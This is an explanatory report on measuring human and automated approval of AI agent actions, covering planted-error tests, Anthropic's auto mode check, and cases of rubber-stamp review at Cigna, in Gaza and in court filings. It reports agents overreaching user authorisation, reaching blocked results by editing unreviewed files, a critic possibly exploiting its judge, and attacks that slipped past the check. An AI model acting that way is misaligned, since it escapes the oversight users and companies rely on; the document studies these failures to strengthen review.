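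Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and about half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic, so much of the gain came from correcting those beliefs. If people were equally accurate on true and false claims, 57.6% would correspond to a d′ of only about 0.4, compared with 1.8 for the best approval screen in Hossain and colleagues' study. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which is another reason to have reviewers decide separately.

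Training can also undermine these methods. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, adding a critic during training kept the weaker judge from losing accuracy. But without limits on the two models, the critic risked learning to exploit the judge. A company that uses a critic should reward it for finding faults that turn out to be real, not for changing the clerk's mind.

### Which causes of harm approval can cover

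How far a company can rely on a measured catch rate depends on why the agent makes harmful proposals.

| Cause | What approval can do | Catch rate to use in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Overreach | Stop it, if the reviewer knows what the user authorised | The result of tests with overreach |
| Honest mistake | Stop it, if the reviewer can check the relevant fact in a source the agent cannot edit | The result of tests with ordinary errors |
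| Instructions planted by an outsider | Stop some attacks, until attackers adapt to the reviewer's checks | The result of tests in which someone tries to fool the reviewer |
| A goal of the agent's own | Stop clumsy attempts | Zero, unless the developer has evidence for a higher figure |

Training on approval can also make overreach and honest mistakes more persuasive, so the rates for those causes hold only if the test errors come from the agent in use or one trained the same way.

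Zero is a reasonable figure for an agent with its own goal, because such an agent can choose among all the harmful actions open to it, including those its reviewer cannot recognise. A clerk who compares account numbers will catch a mismatch whatever the agent's motive. But one harmful proposal a month that the clerk cannot recognise would use up the owner's whole allowance of one harmful action, even if the clerk caught every other error.

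## Testing the reviewer with planted dangerous actions and against an automated check

Catch rates in the studies so far range from about 5% to about 90%, so a company cannot estimate its own clerk's rate from someone else's experiment. Waiting for real errors does not help much either, because the invoice agent makes about ten harmful proposals a month and the company may never discover the ones the clerk approves. It has to plant errors and count how many the clerk refuses.

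### Planting errors among real requests

Testing a reviewer with planted dangerous actions follows a practice from airport security. Officers inspect X-ray images of hand luggage, and a system called threat image projection occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The officer responds as they would to any other bag, and the system then reveals that the threat was not real. This lets the airport keep track of what share of the inserted threats officers catch, and it gives officers practice with objects they might otherwise never see at work.

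An accounts department can do the same. Someone other than the clerk prepares a harmful proposal, such as paying a real supplier's invoice into the wrong account, and the software places it among the day's requests. If the clerk approves it, the gate discards it and no money moves. The agent's own past mistakes are the best test cases, because they come with the kind of explanation the agent writes.

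The clerk may know that the company runs such tests but must not be able to tell which requests are tests. An invented supplier or a batch that always arrives on Monday morning would reveal the tests. Reusing the same few errors would too, because the clerk would learn to recognise them.

The company also has to count false refusals, so someone should look into each real proposal the clerk refused and record whether it was harmless.

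Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, which is hard to arrange. If the clerk reviews the 40 riskiest proposals each day, or 800 a month, and 8 of those 800 are harmful, planting one error a day would raise the harmful share from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 29. Becker and colleagues found that people catch more real targets when extra ones are planted, so the clerk would probably be more watchful while the planting continues. A company that tests for a month and then stops is therefore likely to overestimate how many harmful proposals the clerk catches afterwards.

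### How many planted errors are enough

A clerk who catches 30 planted errors out of 30 may still miss almost one in ten. If the clerk's true miss rate is m and the misses are independent, the chance of catching all n planted errors is

(1 − m)^n

A clerk with a 10% miss rate would still catch all 30 about 4% of the time. A perfect score rules out miss rates above roughly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence, but not lower ones. To rule out miss rates above 1%, the clerk has to catch 300 in a row. In general, n catches without a miss rule out miss rates above about 3/n.

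| Planted errors | Missed | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) | Risk reduction the company can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% | 10-fold |
| 30 | 3 | 24% | 4-fold |
| 59 | 0 | 5% | 20-fold |
| 300 | 0 | 1% | 100-fold |
| 300 | 30 | 13% | 7.5-fold |

At one planted error a day, the clerk needs six weeks to see 30 errors and 15 months to see 300. At the realistic rate of one per 100 requests, 30 errors would take almost four months and 300 would take more than three years. A company with several clerks can pool their results, but the pooled result is only an average and may hide one clerk who approves everything.

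The count also applies to only one kind of error at a time. A clerk who catches 300 duplicate invoices may still miss a changed bank account. Most companies therefore cannot support a claim of a 100-fold reduction, and a more sensible aim is to show a 10-fold reduction for each of three or four important kinds of error.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

Anthropic ran the largest published test of this kind before it made auto mode, its automated check for Claude Code, the default in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

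The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often each caught a command that the other let through, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

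People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so a system that let either people or the check stop a command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

Whether people can overrule the check matters far more. If they could, and decided as they did in the experiment, only the 137 commands that both they and the check stopped would stay blocked, and the combined catch rate would fall to 13%. The real figure should be higher, because someone who knew that the check had blocked a command would probably look harder at it. Even so, a company should not let a clerk release blocked payments with one click. Claude Code sometimes asks the user to authorise an action that the check has blocked, but to get around the check's ban on sending code or secrets outside, users must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

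With this many testers, chance alone could move the 13.6% refusal rate by only about two percentage points. But each tester faced just one dangerous command, so the same rate could mean that every tester refuses about one in seven such commands, or that about a seventh of the testers refuse all of them and the rest refuse none. A company choosing a reviewer would have to give each candidate many planted errors to find out which is true.

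People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the automated check's refusal rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who rushed may also have reached 50 prompts more often, in which case the later figure would describe hastier people. Anthropic does not report whether the vendor randomized the position of the dangerous prompt or whether the comparison adjusts for differences between testers.

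The experiment has no count of the harmless prompts that testers refused, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the automated check blocked. If the testers refused 3% of harmless prompts, as Claude Code's users do with permission prompts in general, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.8, which is poor but better than chance. It was 1.3 for the plain prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study.

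The setting may have lowered the human score. Testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a destructive command could not have harmed their own code, and they may have assumed the researchers would not let them do any damage. But people who know they are in a study often behave more carefully than usual.

Anthropic also evaluated its own product, in an article announcing the product's new default and promoting its benefits. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, finds it entirely believable that people approve dangerous commands out of fatigue, but notes that the automated check still let 11% of them through. He wants more independent confirmation, especially of Anthropic's claims about planted instructions, and prefers to run agents without access to anything they could badly damage.

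### Why smaller studies found higher catch rates

People did much better in the two smaller experiments, by Hossain and colleagues and by Yan, which tested approval screens and permission rules. The three studies differed in how rare harm was, how the prompt described it and how long people worked. The last column of the table gives the estimated catch rate if reviewers had kept the same sensitivity but refused only 3% of harmless proposals.

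| Study | Harmful proposals | Decisions per person | Catch rate | Estimate at 3% false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 6 of 12 | 12 | 45.0% | 27% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best screen | 6 of 12 | 12 | 75.8% | 46% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 18 | 59.6% | 47% |
| Anthropic | 1 per session | Often dozens | 13.6% | Unknown |

Session length explains little of the gap between Anthropic's testers and the volunteers with the plain prompt. Even early in the session, the testers caught only about 17% of the planted dangerous actions, which narrows the gap of 31 percentage points by 3.

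Rarity could explain much more. Reviewers soon learn that refusing is part of the job when every second or third proposal is harmful, and learn the opposite after approving 30 harmless commands in a row. If the volunteers with the plain prompt had refused only 3% of harmless proposals, they would have caught about 27% of the harmful ones. At 1%, they would have caught 14%, almost exactly the rate of Anthropic's testers. The same assumption gives 30% for Yan's participants, so rarity alone is unlikely to explain the difference from that study. These estimates hold sensitivity constant, but people also search less thoroughly when harm is rare, which would lower the catch rate further.

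The content of the prompt may matter about as much. Hossain and colleagues found a 31-point difference between the plain prompt and the best screen with rarity held equal. Yan described each action in everyday language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. A programmer who sees a raw command has to work out what it does before judging it. But Anthropic calls its commands "clearly dangerous", which should have made them easier to refuse than the subtle leaks and unrequested purchases in the other studies.

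The catch rate also depends heavily on which items are planted. Yan's participants mostly allowed the call to the airport and mostly refused the public post, so a researcher could get almost any catch rate between the rates for those two items by changing the mix.

In both smaller studies, people only had to judge proposals, whereas Anthropic's testers also had programming work to finish, which the prompts interrupted. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so nobody knows how many percentage points each accounts for. The 13.6% figure is more relevant for a programmer who approves commands while doing something else. A clerk who sits down to review 40 well-presented payments could reasonably hope for 50% or more, but the company should measure this before counting on it.

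### How the automated check decides

Anthropic's check reviews riskier actions more carefully. As Anthropic describes the original design, actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately. Edits to files inside the current project also run immediately, because the user can review and reverse them later. The user's own narrow rules still apply, but auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run almost any code.

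Everything else, including commands, web requests and actions outside the project, goes to a language model that acts as the reviewer. The model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is no, it reviews the action again and reasons about whether the user authorised it. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode returns the decision to the user.

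The check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text of the files and web pages the agent has read. This prevents the agent from persuading the check with its explanations, and it makes planted instructions less likely to reach the check. However, the check sometimes lacks a relevant fact. If the agent wants to cancel a job that the user never named, the check cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job or invented its name.

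When Anthropic's engineers gave the check the agent's explanations and the results of its actions, it became worse at stopping overreach. It had the fewest misses when they withheld these and the user's messages, but then it blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

They measured its errors on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreach missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial attempts) |
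|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second step cuts false blocks by a factor of about 21 but lets through more than twice as much overreach. This is a sensible trade for programmers who would otherwise turn off all protection. A company might prefer the first step's stricter answer for large payments to new accounts, since it would reduce overreach 15-fold instead of 6-fold.

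The 17% is a rough figure, because with 52 actions the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set includes only actions that an Anthropic employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. The check also did worse on this set than on the commands in the August experiment, where it missed 11%. That fits the check's tendency to treat something the user said as permission, since that mistake is less likely when a command is clearly dangerous and nobody requested it.

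If a check with these error rates reviewed all 10,000 of the invoice agent's monthly actions, ten of them harmful, it would stop about eight of the ten and block about 40 harmless actions. A person who performed like Yan's participants would stop six and refuse about 590 harmless actions. This comparison favors the check, because Anthropic built it for programming and measured its false blocks on its own employees' work. Still, a check for payments would have to block harmless actions about 15 times as often as this one to refuse as many good payments as that person would.

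### Attacks and real sessions

Ordinary overreach is easier to catch than a deliberate attack. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of artificial attacks that got past the check, and Anthropic improved the check in response. On a second set that Anthropic never saw, the improved check caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The second set is better evidence because Anthropic could not tune the check to it.

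Trajectory Labs, another outside company, tested planted instructions against three of Anthropic's models in auto mode, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. The attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. If all 720 were independent, the success rate of such attacks would be below about 0.4%, but 72 scenarios support a limit of only about 4%. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older model, so the result does not cover an attacker who adapts to the current ones. Only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when the latest models ran without the check, so most of the resistance appears to come from the agents themselves, and the evaluation provides little evidence of how much the check adds.

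Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, using accounts whose owners had agreed to such use of their data. Its safety systems flagged some sessions, and a model rated how serious any harm in them was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm meant something like deleting records from a working company database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

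This comparison covers real work, but users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer stories that Vorwerck (2026) wrote for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for much of his work but checks every action himself when he changes live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm simply because the riskiest work happens there.

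Other differences could bias the result in either direction. A session in auto mode usually has more actions between interruptions, which gives the agent more chances to do damage. Blocked attempts might also lead the safety systems to flag sessions where nothing went wrong, which would make auto mode look safer. Both percentages cover only flagged sessions, so neither gives the risk of an ordinary session. The comparison is consistent with the experiment, but a company could not use the ratio of 6.3 to 2.4 as an estimate of the benefit of switching.

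Gusto's own evidence is even weaker. Its team reports that about 10% of sessions included a blocked action and takes this as a sign that the check works. But a block rate, like an approval rate, does not measure how many harmful actions got through.

### Where the check does much worse

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode from outside Anthropic in April 2026. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts for routine software operations tasks, such as cleaning up old files. Each prompt makes the user's aim clear but leaves open exactly what the agent may touch, how widely it may act or how risky the setting is. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared the check's decisions with what the user had authorised.

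The check missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). One reason is that 36.8% of all the actions were edits to project files, which run without review. An agent that could not delete something with the expected command often got the same result by editing a file that recorded it. In the file-cleaning tasks, where agents did this most, the miss rate was 92.9%.

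Sending those edits to the check would not have solved the problem. Among the 160 actions it did evaluate, it blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones. This corresponds to a d′ of about zero, meaning that the check could not tell the two apart on these ambiguous requests.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the research, gives counts that agree with these percentages. Of 142 unauthorised actions, the check stopped 27. Of the 115 it missed, 51 were file edits it never evaluated and 64 were actions it allowed. According to BestHub, a language model labelled which actions were unauthorised and people checked its labels, so some of the disagreement may come from errors in the labels.

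Ji and colleagues see no contradiction with Anthropic's figure of 17%, because they deliberately used vague requests. The agent also sometimes lacked the tool it would normally use, which may have made unreviewed edits more common than in daily work. But vague requests are common in practice, and "clear the backlog" is the kind of instruction a busy manager gives an invoice agent. The person who wrote the request could often say at once whether it covered the disputed bills. AmPermBench did not test people, so it cannot show that they would have done better.

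*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, measured how often agents overreach with approval turned off. Five combinations of agent and model worked through 2,208 versions of 69 tasks. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or went too far. Most of the versions were deliberately vague, so these rates don't estimate p for ordinary work. They suggest that a company can reduce harm before any review by making its instructions specific, especially about which object the agent should change.

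No independent group appears to have repeated either Anthropic's experiment with people or AmPermBench on a newer version of the check. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested auto mode with another company's language model as the reviewer and a non-Anthropic agent. Across 682 programming tasks with a hidden danger, 14.8% ended in harm, compared with 19.7% for the same agent without any approval, a reduction by a factor of only 1.3. The two runs used different agent software, and the other company's model may judge less well than Anthropic's, so the result is better evidence about auto mode's design than about Anthropic's product.

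Wu and colleagues argue that the design fails because it judges a command by its text. A cleanup command that is safe in one project may delete the source code in another. Their alternative, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, gives a separate model a report of what changed, and restores the copy if that model rejects the changes. They tested it on 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a harmless task that had the same request and commands. Caper stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the harmless ones. Without the report of changes, the same reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks.

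Caper's inventors ran this comparison themselves, as Anthropic ran its own. Their test of Caper included no attacker who tried to fool it. The method also fails for actions whose effects leave the computer, such as a bank transfer. But the result applies equally to a person who sees only the command.

### Using the check beyond programming

On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that by 12 November auto mode was also the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan. Scripted sessions still began with manual approval.

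Anthropic's published figures cover only Claude Code, so they do not measure how well the check judges emails, purchases or changes to shared documents. Some business customers had already made exceptions for such actions. Vorwerck quotes an engineering manager at Garner Health, an American health technology company, who set auto mode never to approve messages to other people. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes infrastructure, but its own experiment gives little reason to expect much from that review if it is just one more permission prompt in a long session.

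A company choosing between its clerk and an automated check should give both the same planted errors and keep each from seeing the other's answers. The most useful number is how many errors only the clerk caught. In Anthropic's experiment, people added almost nothing, but they had little information that the check lacked. An accounts clerk with independent supplier records might catch half of what the check misses, which would halve the remaining risk.

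Measuring what the clerk adds to the check takes more planted errors than testing either one alone, because only the errors that the check misses count. If it misses 11%, the company needs about 270 errors to get 30 misses. It can save the clerk's time by running all 270 through the check first and planting only the misses among the clerk's real requests.

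## Telling when sign-off has become nominal

By September, a clerk who caught 18 of 20 planted errors in March may be approving payments without checking them. Sign-off has then become nominal, meaning that approval no longer depends on whether the payment is right. It removes almost none of the risk, but the log looks much as it did before, with an approval for every payment.

A high approval rate is not enough to show that sign-off has become nominal, because a clerk who reviews a good agent should approve nearly everything. The rate also depends on which requests reach the clerk. Some American health insurers exempt doctors with a good record from review. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) explains that these insurers may report lower approval rates because the remaining requests are more doubtful. A company that starts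 letting routine payments through without approval should likewise expect its clerk to approve a smaller share of the rest.

### What the approval log can reveal

Other signs say more, though most of them have an innocent explanation too.

| Sign | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals faster than anyone could check the request | The clerk did not use the evidence | The clerk had already checked it elsewhere |
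| Refusals equally common for risky and routine requests | The clerk cannot tell them apart, or does not try | The risk ranking is poor, or an automated check has already stopped the bad ones |
| The same time on every request, or approvals in bursts | Effort does not depend on difficulty | The requests are alike, or the clerk reads ten and then approves ten |
| Reasons copied from the agent | The clerk may have no reasons of their own | The agent's reason is correct and copying saves typing |
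| Many decisions reversed on appeal | Some first decisions were wrong | New documents arrived, or only people with strong cases appealed |
| Planted errors missed | The clerk misses errors of that kind | Bad luck, if there were only a few |

To find the minimum time a check takes, the company can time a colleague who checks 20 real requests as fast as they can without skipping any steps. If opening the supplier record and comparing account numbers takes at least 12 seconds, a clerk who approved a request in four seconds did not make that comparison. A slow approval doesn't show that the clerk did the check, because they may have spent the time reading email. The company should count the approvals below the minimum instead of taking an average, since a few long decisions can raise the average enough to hide hundreds of very short ones.

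Frequent refusals are no proof of judgement either, since the professionals in the European Commission's experiment rejected fair and discriminatory advice equally often.

### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In a process called PxDx, software compared each claim with Cigna's list of the tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses. It sent mismatches to a medical director, a doctor employed to judge whether care was medically necessary. Former Cigna doctors said the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file, and one said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

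As described, PxDx applies a simple rule and is not strictly AI. Its use still resembles per-action approval, except that the software proposes denying payment, so a director who accepts a bad proposal leaves a patient with a bill.

One Cigna director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if that doctor had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, each claim would have received less than ten seconds. Cigna had the figures to calculate this, because it sent its directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they cleared PxDx cases.

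The speed is strong evidence that the doctors did not read the files, but it does not prove that the denials were wrong. If the list was accurate, most may have been right. Alan Muney, the former executive who helped create PxDx, said it cheaply identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny, and that reviewing each one would have meant hiring many more doctors. An individual review could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as the tests themselves. Cigna had previously paid many such claims without review. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million.

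Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine care and cannot deny anyone treatment, because the review happens after the treatment. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a company statement that neither AI nor an algorithm powers the process.

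Patients sued in July 2023. Their health plans said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that PxDx met this condition because doctors controlled it. Judge Dale Drozd disagreed in March 2025. He wrote that Cigna's reading would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which conflicted with the plain language of the plan. But he was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he considered whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, not whether they were true. He granted the motion in part, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He also found that three plaintiffs had no standing to sue over PxDx, because they did not rebut Cigna's sworn evidence that their claims had not been denied through PxDx. Patients cannot tell from a denial letter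 how long the doctor spent on a claim.

As of August 2026, the case was scheduled for trial at the end of November 2027. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and two named plaintiffs remained, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Both sides proposed 29 October 2026 as the deadline for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent a wider class of patients. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

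### What successful appeals can prove

Appeals seem like a simple way to check whether denials were right. According to ProPublica, a congressional letter sent to Cigna after the PxDx report cited a reversal rate of about 80% for another kind of denial and suggested that PxDx might also be making patients pay for care their insurance should cover.

Later figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the American public health insurance programme for older people. Its insurers often require prior authorisation, which means they must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed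 denials.

The insurers therefore reversed about 9% of all denials. If each reversal corrected a mistake, between 9% and 98% of the denials were wrong, depending on how many of the people who did not appeal also had a good case. The appeals alone do not narrow this range. Even the 9% may overstate careless review, because some requests may have lacked the right documents the first time.

KFF found that in 2025 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. The 67% figure covers fewer insurers and only non-urgent requests, so we can't conclude from it that reversals fell from 2024. Federal inspectors have suggested that Medicare Advantage has the highest rate partly because any denial its insurers uphold goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which may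 lead them to take more care with appeals. A high reversal rate can therefore reflect a good appeals process as well as bad initial decisions.

These figures do not measure PxDx, and they do not separate decisions made with AI from the rest.

Appeals also reveal only the errors that someone has a reason to report. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. An accounts department will hear from a supplier it has underpaid, but probably not from one it has paid twice. The department needs to recheck a random sample of approved payments as well as count complaints.

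### Twenty seconds for each target

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as targets for assassination. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, according to The Washington Times (2024). In Fortune's (2024) summary of their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. Officers knew it was only about 90% accurate. Longreads (2024) quotes a source who said that people often served as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Fortune could not verify these accounts.

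At 20 seconds each, 37,000 decisions would take about 206 hours. If the reported 90% accuracy applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. Checking that a target was male would catch only the mistakes where the system had marked a woman, and spending longer on that check would not have caught any others. A log of decision times would therefore have understated the problem unless it also recorded which evidence the officers opened.

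The IDF, Israel's military, denied the central claims in a statement to the Guardian. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could lawfully attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for each one. Days later, a military spokesman defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged targets, UPI (2024) reported.

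The officers describe an AI system that scores people, while the military describes a database, so the two sides disagree about whether this case involves AI in the strict sense.

Both accounts date from April 2024, and they conflict less about the review itself than they first appear to. A directive can require an independent examination that officers under pressure cut to 20 seconds. However, testimony from six anonymous officers cannot establish what was normal across the whole military. Decision logs could settle much of this, but neither account includes any. If the reports of hurried review are correct, the likely cause is a mix of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue, according to *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI.

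### Invented cases in court filings

A lawyer who signs a brief vouches for the cases it cites, but chatbots sometimes invent cases. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a judge sanctioned two New York lawyers in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such material. It contained 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company that analysed the entries. Of the 1,492 from the United States, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025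 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

The database cannot show what share of lawyers sign without checking. Charlotin notes that it does not cover all fake citations, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs contained no errors. Wider use of AI and more suspicious judges could explain part of the rise. An entry may record only a warning, and just 116 of the 587 lawyers' entries include a professional sanction.

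Individual cases show more about how the checking failed. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. He said he had found his cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but he never checked the citations himself. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the judge entered a default judgment against his client in February 2026, after further false citations, and in October ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in costs.

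In Louisiana, a law clerk caught invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). He said he had believed the output was accurate. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations and fined him $1,000 in May 2026.

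More reviewers did not help an Illinois firm that a court sanctioned in December 2025. The partner who drafted the text with ChatGPT knew that other partners would review it, but the lead lawyer did not regard checking the cases as part of his final review. According to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*, the firm's own policy required meticulous review of anything AI produced. The firm apologised for a "serious lapse in professionalism", and the sanctions totalled 60,000 dollars.

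A written account of a review, like a signature, can be given without a real review. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a lawyer said under oath that her typical process included manually comparing each citation with legal databases. The judge concluded that she could not have done so in this case, because the comparison would have exposed the fake citations at once. He fined her $2,500, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026).

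### Expertise without checking

The doctors, intelligence officers and lawyers had all trained for the judgement they were supposed to make. The National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours* (2026) describes a federal prosecutor with thirty years of experience who resigned in March 2026 after filing an AI-drafted brief without adequate review.

Sign-off became nominal for different reasons in these cases. If the reports are accurate, Cigna's doctors had neither the time nor much reason to check, since the company tracked their speed and saved money on each denial. The Israeli officers reportedly had too many names to check. The lawyers had a strong reason to check, because they risked fines and their reputations, but some had lost the habit or assumed that a colleague or another round of AI had already checked. More staff might have helped the officers but would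 not have helped the Illinois firm, where several partners had already handled the brief.

The signs would also have looked different in each case. The Cigna and Lavender columns rest on the press reports, which the accused dispute.

| Sign | Cigna | Lavender | Court filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 1.2 seconds, too short to read a file | 20 seconds, enough to confirm sex but not to weigh intelligence | Usually unrecorded |
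| Refusals by risk | Unknown, because the spreadsheet counted only denials | Unknown | Invented cases stayed in beside real ones |
| Uniform timing | Batches of 50 | The same brief check for most targets | Acceptance of a whole draft at once |
| Copied reasons | A standard phrase, "not medically necessary" | No duty to examine the system's reasons | The AI's own quotations in the brief |
| Reversals | Few, because few patients appeal | Too late for anyone killed | Frequent exposure, because opponents and judges can look up a case |
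| A suitable planted error | A claim that the patient's file clearly justifies | A civilian's record in a simulated exercise | An invented case in a practice draft |

Timing data alone would have been enough to warn of the problem at Cigna. It would have helped less with the lawyers, whose firms could have found the problem by looking up every cited case before filing.

### A monthly routine with halting thresholds

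Suppose the invoice clerk reviews the 40 riskiest proposals each day, or 800 a month, and the company's case for using the agent assumes that the clerk catches 90% of the harmful ones. Someone who is not responsible for paying invoices on time would then do the following:

1. Every day, multiply the number of approvals by the shortest possible checking time and compare the result with the time the clerk spent.
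2. Over the month, plant 20 errors among the real requests.
3. Compare the refusal rate for the riskiest 200 requests with the rate for the other 600.
4. Recheck 50 randomly chosen approvals against company records.
5. Count complaints, refunds and corrected payments, sorted by kind.

| Measure | Investigate | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Checking time needed | More than half the time spent | More than all the time spent |
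| Approvals below the shortest checking time | More than 5% | More than 20% |
| Planted errors missed, out of 20 | 4 | 5 or more |
| Refusal rate for the riskiest 200 | No higher than for the rest | No higher for two months running |
| Harmful payments among the 50 rechecked | – | 1 or more |
| Complaints and corrections | Twice the usual number | A serious loss that the required check would have prevented |
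| Reasons that repeat the agent's wording | More than half | Not on this sign alone |

The planted errors are the main way to tell whether sign-off has become nominal. A clerk who really catches 90% of them would miss five or more out of 20, causing a halt, in about 4% of months, compared with about 95% of months for a clerk whose catch rate had fallen to 60%. A fall to 75% would cause a halt in only 59% of months, so it might take two or three months to show.

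Rechecking 50 approvals is a weaker test. If eight of the 800 requests are harmful and the clerk approves all of them, a random sample of 50 will include at least one of them in only about 40% of months. But rechecking can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

The timing and refusal thresholds are matters of judgement, and a company should adjust them after its first few months. It should not make them targets for the clerk, who could meet a minimum time by waiting. A refusal rate that is the same for the riskiest requests as for the rest deserves attention because it is unlikely to be chance. If a clerk truly refuses 9% of the riskiest requests and 3% of the rest, fewer than one month in 100 would show no difference.

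Even a clerk who still catches 90% of planted errors on average has about a 40% chance of missing five or more in at least one month of a year. A halt should therefore start an investigation, not a disciplinary case.

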